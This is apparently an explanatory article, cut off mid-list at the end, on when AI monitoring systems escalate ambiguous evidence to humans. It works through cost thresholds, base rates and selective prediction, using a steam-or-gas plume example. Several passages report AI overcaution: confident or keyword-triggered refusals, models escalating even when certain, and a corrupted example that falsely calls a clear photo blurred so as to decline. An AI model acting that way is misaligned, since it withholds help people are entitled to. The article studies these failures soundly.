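# Training AI systems to escalate rather than guess when sensor evidence is ambiguous

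## When sensor evidence fits both a harmless and a dangerous reading

In automated monitoring, escalating a case means passing it, with its evidence, to someone better placed to decide. Machine-learning models don't do this by default. An ordinary image classifier returns a label for any picture, however poor the picture or strange its contents. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces work on models that can decline to answer back to 1970. Newer vision-language models take images or video together with text and answer in text, so they can describe a scene, state what they cannot make out and write a message to a human operator. They need training to do so at the right moments, which requires first working out which moments those are.

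Suppose an AI system monitoring a chemical plant through cameras sees a pale plume beside a valve. The plume may be steam, which the plant vents all day, or gas leaking from the line. The system can carry on, which is harmless if the plume is steam but may kill people if it is gas. It can shut the plant down, which would lose a day's production unnecessarily if the plume is steam. It can ask a person. It can also gather more evidence by waiting ten seconds, turning a second camera toward the valve, or reading a gas sensor if there is one nearby.

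Steam and leaking gas can look alike. Natural gas is colourless, but a leak of highly volatile liquid can form a fog-like cloud in humid air, according to the National Volunteer Fire Council's guide for first responders, *Sights Smells Sounds of Pipeline Leak* (2025). *Pipeline Leak Recognition and What to Do*, from the US pipeline regulator PHMSA, lists "vaporous fogs" and hissing among the signs of a leak, and steam produces both. Optical gas imaging, which uses infrared to make invisible gas visible, is the obvious way to tell gas from steam, but it is least dependable around steam. The US protocol for it, eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 60*, recommends against surveying in steam, fog or mist.

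A white cloud at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, was interpreted in two ways after a fire there on August 6, 2012. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) draft *Interim Investigation Report Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013) says that a corroded pipe ruptured and released hydrocarbon fluid, part of which formed a large vapour cloud that engulfed nineteen employees. It says the flammable portion ignited just over two minutes after the rupture, and all nineteen escaped. Photographs taken from a pier about nine miles away, which CSB (2012) released two weeks after the fire, show a whitish cloud and then, after ignition, black smoke. KQED reported Chevron's response that the white cloud might have been a by-product of fire-fighting and that it was premature to comment on its composition. Chevron had an obvious interest in that explanation, and people on the site already knew about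 a leak, but the cloud's colour could not have ruled the explanation out.

### What makes evidence ambiguous

Sensor evidence is ambiguous when it supports two or more readings that call for different actions but doesn't show which is true. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) defines an ambiguous image in almost the same way, adding that one of the responses must be unsafe.

The phrase "different actions" limits the definition to uncertainty that affects what the plant should do. The plume might be steam from a worn seal or from a scheduled release, but if the plant would carry on in either case, the uncertainty doesn't matter for safety monitoring. For a plant monitor, "in the data" should mean everything the system can consult when it has to decide, including the pressure log and the day's work permits. If a permit shows a steam release at that valve at that hour, the case is no longer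 ambiguous, even if the picture is still puzzling. Reddy and colleagues count only the image itself, because they study models that answer questions about a single picture.

Reddy and colleagues give the example of a pile of unlabelled capsules, which might be vitamins or illegal drugs. A better photograph won't help, because the two can look identical, but a labelled bottle or a laboratory test would settle it. The evidence is ambiguous if the user asks how to store the capsules or whether to take them, because the two readings call for different answers, but not if the user asks how many there are. Reddy and colleagues want the ambiguity to persist even without a question. That makes sense for labelling a dataset, but a system that has to act must judge the evidence in light of the decision it faces.

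The timer is a harder case. An image shows a digital display with exposed wires on a workbench, among loose tools and screws, and the user asks what to do before powering it or taking it apart. It could be a hobby project or a bomb. Most people would confidently assume it was a hobby project, and they'd nearly always be right. The case is still ambiguous, because the definition requires only that the data support both readings, not that they be equally likely. In safety monitoring, one reading is usually much more likely than the other.

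Another example is an image of a man low on the pavement, one leg kicked up, in front of a crowd. He may be breakdancing, or he may have fallen. A single frame is as ambiguous as the capsules, but a video probably isn't, since a few seconds on either side would show whether he gets up and carries on. The ambiguity depends on the data the system has, so a system that has a video feed but judges one frame at a time could probably avoid it by using more of the video.

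(Image generators made the ambiguous training pictures in *HumblePRM*, on instructions to keep the scene undecidable, and Reddy and colleagues did not check the ambiguity labels against human annotators. The pictures are good for testing a definition. They are no guide to how often such scenes turn up in front of real cameras.)

### Noise, novelty and misreading

Three other conditions produce the same hesitation, or ought to, and each has a different remedy.

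Noise is a defect in the picture, such as condensation on the lens, darkness or too few pixels, and a better picture of the same scene would settle the question. The plume would stay ambiguous, because a better picture would show the same white vapour with crisper edges. The line between noise and ambiguity isn't perfectly sharp. A distant plume in a blurry frame can have both problems, and *HumblePRM* includes low-fidelity capture, which on this account is mostly noise, among its ten categories of ambiguity. The distinction is still useful for deciding whether to buy a better camera or a gas sensor.

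A case is novel when the model's training data contained nothing like it. Statisticians often distinguish between uncertainty that comes from the data (aleatoric) and uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic). An appendix to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, explains that more training examples should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty falls only if someone measures additional features. For example, if steam and gas look the same in photographs, ten thousand more photographs won't help a model tell them apart, but a hydrocarbon reading might.

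A plant that relies on a novelty detector to catch its doubtful cases will miss the plume, because white vapour beside a valve is about the most familiar sight in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a filter separate from the main model can catch novelty by comparing a new image with the training set, but a filter has to use the main model's output to catch ambiguity.

In a plain misperception, the evidence is clear but the model misreads it, which can easily be mistaken for ambiguity. *Industrial Smoke Detection and Visualization* (2018) describes software that detected industrial smoke in camera footage but could not clearly tell white smoke from steam. Its steam filter assumed large clouds of steam, a slow and steady wind, and a source inside the detection window. Where those assumptions failed, the project relied on volunteers to remove the steam by eye. If the volunteers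 sorted the images correctly, the images contained enough information to tell smoke from steam, and the software failed to use it. Hendrickx and colleagues would still call this a case for "ambiguity rejection", because they include models too simple for their task under that heading. The distinction matters for repairing the system, because a better model would have fixed the smoke detector but could not have done so if the images had lacked that information.

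Escalation also handles misperception worst, because a model that has misread a scene may not register any uncertainty. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two small public detectors on 4,306 test images and examined the worst errors of one of them. On the missed images shown in the paper, the detector had marked nothing, even with its confidence cut-off at 0.001, so no threshold for asking a person would have caught them. One of the misses was a large white plume from a power station's cooling towers. The dataset labels it as smoke, but Sandireddy calls it arguably ambiguous, and it's quite possible that the detector was right and the label wrong.

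A system can also make the opposite mistake and treat clear evidence as ambiguous. In one deliberately corrupted training example in *HumblePRM*, the written description of a clear photograph wrongly calls the players' uniforms blurred, and the answer then declines to name the baseball team, which looks prudent to a reader who hasn't seen the photograph.

Current evidence suggests that a running system has only a limited ability to tell these conditions apart. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. They also cite experiments in which numerical estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so both estimates were mostly measuring the same thing. Engineers can use the categories to investigate a failure and choose a remedy, but they shouldn't count on the model to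 assign the correct category to each plume. Kirchhof and colleagues also point out that a system that can ask somebody may be able to reduce uncertainty that looks irreducible from a fixed input.

### Escalation and its neighbours

Asking a control-room operator helps only if the operator has something besides the same frame to go on, such as the pressure on the line, a radio link to the maintenance crew, or the knowledge that this valve leaks a little steam on cold mornings. Otherwise the operator has to guess too. Sending someone to look can be dangerous. PHMSA tells members of the public who suspect a leak to leave on foot and not to look for the source, and the Richmond cloud illustrates why.

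A system abstains when it gives no verdict, whether or not it tells anyone. A monitor that writes "uncertain" to a log file nobody reads has abstained, but nobody knows to check the plume. A system can also escalate without abstaining. The message "Probably steam, about a 1% chance of gas, please check the line pressure" contains both a verdict and a request, which makes it more useful than one that only admits doubt.

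Refusal means declining a request, usually because helping might do harm. It suits a chatbot that someone has asked about capsules, but a plant monitor has no request to decline, and doing nothing just means carrying on as before. Refusals can also be overconfident. Reddy and colleagues score a confident refusal on an ambiguous image as an error, just as they do a confident answer, because in both cases the model has treated the image as clear. Li and Liu (2026) similarly warn in *EviSafe* that a model may refuse because of a sensitive keyword while missing the hazard in the picture, and that a test that counts refusals will still score the refusal as correct.

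An alarm signals danger and calls for a response, such as clearing the area, while an escalation raises an open question for someone to decide. Using a plant's existing siren for every doubtful plume would turn each puff of steam into a false alarm, and people who hear enough false alarms stop hurrying.

Escalating a case does not by itself move the valve. While the system waits for an answer, it takes a holding action, which might be to slow the flow, stop it, or choose to leave everything running. The reviewer is the person who receives the escalated case and decides it. At Richmond, a reviewer who took five minutes would have answered about three minutes after ignition. Without a suitable holding action, escalating can have the same effect as carrying on, even if the system asks the right person the right question.

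### Why most flagged plumes are steam

A monitor can miss a real danger by treating it as harmless, or raise a false alarm by reporting or treating a harmless case as dangerous. The miss rate is the share of real dangers that the system misses, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. An operator looking at a flagged plume wants to know the chance that it is a leak. That chance depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs among all the cases the system sees.

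Say a detector catches 99% of leaks and flags only 1% of harmless plumes, and say one plume in 10,000 is a leak. Over a million plumes, the expected counts are these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless plumes | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All plumes | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 flagged plumes, 99 are leaks. That is 0.98%, or about one in a hundred, from a detector that most people would describe as 99% accurate. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in general form:

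P(leak | flag) = P(flag | leak) × P(leak) ÷ [P(flag | leak) × P(leak) + P(flag | harmless) × P(harmless)]

With the numbers in, the right-hand side is 0.000099 ÷ (0.000099 + 0.009999).

The arithmetic is easier to remember as odds. Before the flag, the odds of a leak are 1 to 9,999. A flag is 99 times as likely from a leak as from a harmless plume, so it multiplies the odds by 99, which makes them 1 to 101. The flag is strong evidence, but a leak is still unlikely because the odds were so low before it. The multiplier also measures how ambiguous an image is. If leaks and steam produced the same image equally often, the multiplier would be 1, and the image would leave the odds unchanged.

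If instead one plume in 100 on a particular line is a leak, perhaps because inspectors have found the pipe walls badly thinned, a flag from the same detector means an even chance of a leak. So a system that judges the image without the maintenance record can be badly wrong about the probability even if it reads the image correctly. At Richmond, where staff had found a leak on the pipe before it ruptured, one in 10,000 would have been far too low a starting estimate of the chance that a white cloud nearby was a leak.

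The invented detector's accuracy is also rather generous. When Sandireddy set the thresholds to miss no more than 5% of images with fire or smoke, the two detectors flagged between 1.2% and 3.0% of the harmless ones, depending on how the software combined its detections into a score. With a 1% target, they flagged between 6.7% and 21.9%. Fog and clouds were among the main causes of false alarms. These figures are for fire and smoke in still images, so they don't transfer directly to gas leaks, but they give a rough idea of the scale. If a gas detector caught 99% of leaks and had a false alarm rate between 6.7% and 21.9%, then at the original base rate, between one in 680 and one in 2,200 flagged plumes would be a leak.

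Even at the generous figure, the chance of a gas cloud over a working plant is only 1%. That may well deserve a look, depending on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, but a reviewer who checks a hundred such plumes will, on average, find that ninety-nine are steam.

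## How unequal costs set the point at which to escalate

Whether it is worth reviewing ninety-nine cases of steam to catch one leak depends on the cost of each outcome. Suppose a missed leak costs 1,000, a needless shutdown 50 and a review 1. The unit doesn't matter, because multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change any decision. The 1,000 is the extra damage from missing a leak rather than shutting down in time, so a justified shutdown counts as zero. Continuing to run the plant when there is only steam also counts as zero.

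Let p be the probability that the plume is gas, given everything the system can consult. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right and answers in time. The average cost of each choice is then:

- carry on: 1,000 × p
- shut down: 50 × (1 − p)
- escalate: 1

Escalating costs less than carrying on when 1 < 1,000p, which means p > 0.001. It costs less than shutting down when 1 < 50(1 − p), which means p < 0.98. Between those limits, escalating costs less on average than either alternative. The flagged plume with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a leak is well inside this range, because a hundred such reviews cost 100 and catch, on average, one leak that would have cost 1,000. If the system knows only the base rate of one in 10,000, it should carry on, because doing so costs 0.1 on average, a tenth of the cost of a review.

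If nobody is available to ask, the system has to choose between carrying on and shutting down. The two choices have the same expected loss when 1,000p = 50(1 − p), where p is the probability that the plume is gas, so p = 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 0.048. Above that threshold the system should shut down, even though a plume with a 4.8% chance of being gas is twenty times as likely to be steam. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point with a large credit card payment, which a bank can rationally refuse even if it is most likely legitimate.

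The option of declining to decide is older. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading badly printed characters as a problem of minimising expected cost, with a cost set in advance for each kind of decision. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting a case and showed how the error rate depends on the share of cases rejected. For two classes, if either error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the rule is to reject whenever the probability lies between c and 1 − c, or between 0.2 and 0.8 when c = 0.2. The plume's range is lopsided because a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that applying the rule requires knowing only which side of each limit the probability falls on, so a monitor watching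 the plume will still escalate correctly even if it can't tell 5% from 20%.

### Two ways to get the numbers wrong

Elkan warns that people easily measure different costs from different starting points. The cost table published with a German dataset on bank loans assigns a cost of 0 to refusing a bad borrower and 1 to refusing a good one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. The same mistake is easy to make with the plume, because a shutdown loses a day's production whether or not there was a leak. Measured from one baseline, shutting down always costs 50, a missed leak costs 1,050, and a perfect reviewer costs 1 + 50p, since the plant still has to shut down for the real leaks. Subtracting 50p from all three gives the costs used above, so those were consistent. Someone who took 1,000 as the whole cost of a missed leak, but still assigned no cost to a justified shutdown,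 would be making the mistake Elkan describes. Here it would hardly matter, because it would only move the lower limit from 0.00105 to 0.001.

A wrong base rate does far more damage. Because leaks are rare, engineers often train a detector on equal numbers of leaks and harmless plumes. Suppose such a detector gives a plume a 99% probability of being a leak. Elkan proves how to correct this probability when the base rate changes but leaks and harmless plumes still look as they did in training. At a plant where one plume in 10,000 is a leak, the corrected probability is about 1%, by the same odds arithmetic as for a flagged plume. A system that used the uncorrected figure would shut down the plant when it should have asked a person.

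### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Now let the reviewer miss 10% of real leaks and wrongly confirm 5% of harmless plumes. (Both rates are invented; real ones vary with the task and the workload.) Escalating then has three costs:

- the review itself: 1
- leaks that the reviewer dismisses: 0.10 × 1,000 × p = 100p
- steam for which the reviewer shuts the plant down: 0.05 × 50 × (1 − p) = 2.5 − 2.5p

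The total is 3.5 + 97.5p. Setting it equal to the cost of carrying on gives the lower limit:

1,000p = 3.5 + 97.5p, so 902.5p = 3.5, and p ≈ 0.004

Setting it equal to the cost of shutting down gives the upper limit:

50 − 50p = 3.5 + 97.5p, so 46.5 = 147.5p, and p ≈ 0.32

| Chance of gas | Carry on | Shut down | Escalate, perfect reviewer | Escalate, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 50.0 | 1 | 3.5 |
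| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 1 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 1 | 52.3 |
| 99% | 990 | 0.5 | 1 | 100.0 |

The upper limit moves much further than the lower one, from 0.98 to 0.32. At a 50% chance of gas, a reviewer who dismisses one leak in ten allows an average loss of 50, already twice the cost of shutting down. Above 0.32, the system should shut down immediately without asking first, and explain why afterwards. This applies to the line with thinned pipe walls, where a flag meant an even chance of a leak.

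For other costs, write M for a miss, F for a needless shutdown, r for a review, m for the reviewer's miss rate and f for the rate at which the reviewer wrongly confirms harmless cases. The limits are:

lower = (r + fF) ÷ [(1 − m)M + fF]

upper = [(1 − f)F − r] ÷ [(1 − f)F + mM]

If the lower limit is above the upper one, nothing is worth escalating. This happens with a reviewer who tosses a coin, for whom the lower limit is 0.050 and the upper is 0.046. It also happens with the reviewer with error rates of 10% and 5% if a review costs more than about 40. The formulas assume that the reviewer's error rates are the same for every plume. This is optimistic, because a plume that the system can't classify confidently may well be hard for the reviewer too.

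Doctors have used this rule for decades, with a diagnostic test in place of the reviewer. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived one probability of disease below which a doctor should withhold treatment and another above which the doctor should treat without testing. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for both thresholds that match the ones above when testing has no cost. They also report thresholds that researchers inferred from clinicians' answers about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For stable inpatients, testing made sense when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable inpatients, whom a missed diagnosis endangers more, the range was 0.08% to 23%. Both thresholds fall when a missed diagnosis does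 more harm, so doctors should sometimes treat an unstable patient immediately when they should test a stable patient with the same probability of disease.

### Does a costly miss mean escalating early?

People often argue that since misses cost more than false alarms, a system should escalate early. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. A missed leak costs far more than a needless shutdown.
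2. A review costs far less than either.
3. The reviewer is usually right, and in time.
4. The system's probability is roughly correct.
5. The best policy is the one with the lowest average cost, counting everyone's losses on one scale.

The conclusion is that the system should escalate even when the plume is probably steam.

Escalating is better than shutting down only if reviews are cheap and reliable, which needs to be checked separately from the cost of a miss. The usual short explanation mentions only the high cost of a miss, which by itself supports shutting down early, at a leak probability of 4.8% in the example. A late answer counts as a miss, as it would have at Richmond. If the reviewer's verdict came too late or was wrong for half of all real leaks, the escalation range would shrink to leak probabilities between 0.7% and 8.5%.

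False alarms can injure people, since an abrupt shutdown can strain equipment and someone may fall during an evacuation. These injuries can be included in the cost of a needless shutdown. Raising that cost from 50 to 500 changes the range of probabilities that warrant escalation to roughly 0.028 to 0.82. The one-in-a-hundred plume no longer qualifies, because the fallible reviewer would order too many dangerous shutdowns over steam. Escalating it would be worthwhile only if the reviewer wrongly confirmed fewer than about 1.6% of harmless plumes. With a perfect reviewer, the lower limit wouldn't move. The risk of injury is therefore a reason against acting on slight suspicion and against asking a reviewer who orders shutdowns too readily, but not against escalation itself.

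People who set a threshold by intuition may put it far from the calculated value. de Rooij and colleagues found that most physicians would not treat for tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, while calculations based on expected outcomes put the threshold at around 2% to 3%. They suggest one possible reason is that clinicians mind harm from treating more than harm from not treating. That preference may be a bias or a value that the calculation leaves out. Either way, a plant that sets its limits by asking operators what feels right could be off by a factor of ten.

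If the cost of a miss is set high enough, the system will escalate every plume. Suppose an explosion could reach the town, and someone sets the cost of a miss at a million. With a perfect reviewer, the lower limit falls to one in a million, so even a plume at the base rate of one in 10,000 goes to review. With the fallible reviewer, the upper limit also falls, to about 0.0005. At ten million, it drops below one in 10,000 and the system shuts down for every plume, so nobody who really held those values would open the plant.

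The cost assigned to a miss is usually wrong. It should be an average over the outcomes of all missed leaks, most of which don't destroy a town. If one in a thousand costs a million and the rest cost 100 each, the average is about 1,100, close to the original figure. If the average really is in the millions, the arithmetic is right and the plant needs better evidence, such as a gas sensor. *Removable Defects* (2026), a theoretical paper on escalation, accepts that rising stakes push a detector "toward paranoia", and concludes that a system is badly built if nobody can revise the costs that set its threshold. It also calculates that the running cost of a sufficiently sensitive detector grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. However, proving that the detector has such a low miss rate takes a number of labelled fatal examples proportional to the stakes, and no plant has thousands of those.

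The cost of a review also rises as reviews pile up, even before tired reviewers start making more mistakes. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models handle errors of unequal cost, treats a limited budget for follow-up work as a "shadow price" on each unnecessary refusal. Engineers at the plant can apply the same idea. If the rule sends 300 plumes a day to people who can check 100, they can raise r until it sends 100. At r = 10 the fallible reviewer's range narrows to between 0.014 and 0.25, so the one-in-a-hundred plume goes unreviewed. Understaffing causes that loss, and engineers can use the calculation to measure it.

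**The losses fall on different people.** Elkan's method counts the losses of a single agent. At a plant, the company loses production, the crew and neighbours are exposed to the gas, and the reviewer gets woken at night. If the company bears only 200 of the 1,000 lost in a missed leak and counts only its own share, the lower limit rises from 0.4% to 1.9%. The system then doesn't tell anyone about a plume with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a leak. Counting everybody's losses fixes that error, provided that someone other than the production manager counts them. It doesn't settle whether it's fair to endanger one group to save another group money, because a total doesn't show who bears the losses. A limit on the risk to the people exposed addresses that question more directly than putting a price on the harm.

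### Capping errors instead of pricing them

Some harms are hard to put a numerical cost on. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives anxiety and pain as examples from disease screening, and Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, say that assigning costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral". Both papers discuss an alternative that goes back to Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Neyman and Pearson wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger to the community and current ethics. They said mathematics could show how to control both risks, but the balance "must be left to the investigator".

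The Neyman-Pearson approach caps the rate of the more serious error, then makes the other error as rare as possible. For the plant, that might mean missing at most 5% of leaks with as few false alarms as the detector allows. Engineers can score a set of known leaks and put the threshold where no more than 5% of the scores fall below it. They don't have to decide how much worse a missed leak is than a false alarm. They also don't need to know how common leaks are, because the miss rate is calculated only from leaks.

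Sandireddy set the thresholds for fire and smoke detectors in this way. With a 5% cap on misses overall, the detectors caught more than 99% of images showing both fire and smoke but only about 91% to 92% of those showing smoke alone. The easy cases offset the hard ones in the overall rate. A plant that caps only its overall miss rate could likewise meet the cap while missing most of its small leaks, so it should set a separate cap for any kind of leak its operators especially want to catch. It would also need enough examples of each kind, since 5% of twenty recorded leaks is a single leak. *Tightening Control* adds that a method cannot both converge on the ideal classifier and guarantee the cap from a finite sample.

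Capping the miss rate still trades one error against the other. If the 5% cap puts the threshold for shutting down at a 1% chance of gas, the plant is behaving as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a needless shutdown. Anyone who finds that ratio absurd has a reason to change the cap. Still, the cap is probably the better tool for a regulator, who can debate and inspect a miss rate more easily than a price on a life.

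Capping only one error rate may leave the other intolerably high. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) addresses this by letting the classifier leave some cases undecided. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) cap both error rates and minimise abstention, which they describe as the trade-off for controlling both. Their method draws one region that contains nearly all the leaks and another that contains nearly all the harmless plumes. The system abstains where the regions overlap, and a plant would send those cases to the reviewer. The caps cover only the system's own verdicts, not the reviewer's. If the system misses 1% of leaks and escalates half of all leaks to a reviewer who misses 10% of those, the plant misses 6% of leaks overall.

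Designers can also cap false alarms and catch as many dangers as possible within that limit. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this for a driving aid that listens for hidden hazards, and shows that a low percentage can still mean frequent false alarms. Capping the share of hazard-free time windows that trigger an alarm at 1% produced 58 false alarms an hour, and capping it at 5% produced 262. The hourly figures are rough because they come from about six minutes of hazard-free sound, but a control room couldn't use an alarm that sounded once a minute.

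Expected costs depend on the base rate, which nobody knows at a new plant. A minimax rule deals with this by picking the option with the lowest worst-case cost. The rule is far too cautious if it covers every conceivable base rate. The worst-case cost is then 1,000 for carrying on, 101 for asking the fallible reviewer and 50 for shutting down, so the plant shuts down for every plume.

The rule is more useful when applied to a range of base rates that engineers can defend. If they are confident that between one plume in 10,000 and one in 1,000 is a leak, a flag that multiplies the odds by 99 means a chance of gas between 1% and 9%. The worst cases are about 90 for carrying on, 50 for shutting down and 12 for escalating, so the system should escalate. If the base rate might be as high as one in 100, the chance of gas could reach 50%, and shutting down is slightly better, at 50 against 52 for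 escalating. Better leak records could therefore prevent many shutdowns.

### Whether language models follow the rule

A designer can compute the limits in ordinary code and apply them to the model's probability, or state the costs in the prompt and rely on the model to weigh them. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how well eight models from four families weigh stated costs: two sizes of Qwen3.5, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two Llama models and two Mistral models. The cases were text records of hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and film ratings, plus a set of moral dilemmas as a side check, with no images or sensor data.

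Under Chow's rule, which assigns every error the same cost, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as escalating, the threshold is 75%. A plume monitor would need two thresholds because its two kinds of error have different costs. With a perfect reviewer, it would have to be 99.9% sure before identifying a plume as steam and continuing to operate, and 98% sure before identifying it as gas and shutting down.

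Each test had two turns. In the first turn, the model read a record and predicted the outcome, such as whether the lender approved the loan. It usually also received a hint with an accuracy figure, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 were approved. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fitted a line to each model's escalation rate at different accuracy levels and found where it crossed 50%, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

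The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means the fitted line predicts that the model will escalate more than half the time even when it is certain to be right. Size and family didn't predict the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points higher than that of the larger GPT-5-mini. Since these prompts stated no costs, no threshold was wrong in itself. But someone who swaps one model for another may unknowingly change how often the system escalates.

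The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hint and finding which accuracy level would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The inference is indirect, since removing the number from the prompt might itself change how often a model escalates. The lookup is also less certain because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. The finding that averages can hide errors seems more reliable. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80% against a true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments.

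The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and scored how often each made the cost-minimising choice:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both reasoning and a reason to be careful. GPT-5-mini gained from either, though even its baseline included a little reasoning that the researchers couldn't switch off. Reasoning without a reason to be careful can make a model perform worse, and Lei and colleagues found this with newer models too. With reasoning turned on, MiMo V2.5 answered 74% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 60%, but it declined only 58% of the questions it should have declined, down from 82%. Its overall utility score fell.

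Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples did better still. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in every case but one, which was borderline, even on film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84% on the two datasets they checked. The model made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. The 84% overstates the model's ability, because at extreme cost ratios almost any figure leads to the right choice. At a cost ratio of four, where the figure matters, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

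The training taught the model to apply the rule to a probability that someone else supplied, but a camera pointed at a valve doesn't provide that probability. The study also assumes two possible outcomes and fixed, known costs. Both assumptions are easier to meet with loan records than with plumes.

Other experiments suggest that stating the costs often has very little effect on when a model abstains. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave trivia questions to twelve versions of small open models, with a scoring rule that made abstaining worthwhile below a stated confidence. Adding a line that told the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it. The models barely responded to the threshold even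 when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. Plant operators who rewrite a prompt and see more escalations therefore can't conclude that the model is weighing costs. To test that, they would need to vary the stated costs and check that the escalations change with them.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose. Applying the cost-minimising rule to their decisions from outside the model could improve their results on a hard exam. In 2001, Elkan similarly recommended training the classifier normally, then computing the decision explicitly from its probabilities. An outside rule is probably safer for a plant monitor, since engineers can read the limits, test them and change them when the costs change. But it still depends on the probabilities. When Moon calibrated an outside threshold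 on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse at a 75% threshold than simply giving the model the option to say "I abstain".

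## Selective prediction and what its guarantees cover

An engineer who puts the threshold outside the model can also ask for a guarantee on it, for example that no more than 1% of the system's own verdicts will be wrong. Such guarantees are part of selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, describe it as a pair of functions: a predictor that gives an answer, and a selector that releases the answer if the model's confidence meets a cut-off and withholds it otherwise. If the predictor calls the plume steam with 97% confidence and the cut-off is 95%, the verdict stands. At 90% confidence the system abstains, and the plant needs a further step to send the case to a reviewer.

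Coverage is the share of cases the model answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Take ten plumes, ranked from the most confident verdict to the least, with wrong verdicts at ranks 4, 9 and 10:

| Verdicts released | Coverage | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

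A stricter cut-off usually lowers the risk, but here the risk is higher when the model answers four cases than when it answers eight, because it was confident but wrong about the fourth. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces to work by El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010.

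The area under the curve summarizes the curve in one number, which Luo and colleagues also use as a training target. For a finite set of cases, it is the average selective risk across all possible coverages, or 14.1% for the ten plumes. A model that ranked its three errors last would score 6.5%, and random ranking would average 30%. The single error at rank 4 accounts for more than three quarters of the 14.1%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects to this weighting and proposes dividing the number of released errors by the number of all cases, instead of by the number of released cases. With ten cases, moving an error from last place to first multiplies its weight by 29 under the usual measure and by 10 under the proposed one. A plant runs at one cut-off, though, so the point on the curve at that cut-off matters more than either area.

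Good ranking and accurate probabilities are different things. A model that gave all ten verdicts a confidence of 70% would be perfectly calibrated, since seven of them are right, but no cut-off could separate the right ones from the wrong ones. A model that gave 52% to every right verdict and 51% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated and rank them perfectly. Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. A plant that wants to release the best 80% of verdicts needs only the ranking, whereas the escalation range also needs the probabilities to be right near its limits. (Whether a model's confidence deserves trust on either count is a separate question.)

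### Certifying a threshold

The right answers on the first three plumes in the table are too little evidence to justify setting the cut-off there and promising an error rate of zero. Even if the true error rate were 63%, three right answers in a row would turn up about one time in twenty.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out a procedure that allows for luck of this kind:

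1. Freeze the model and run it on labelled cases held back from training.
2. Record an uncertainty score for each answer, and whether the answer was wrong.
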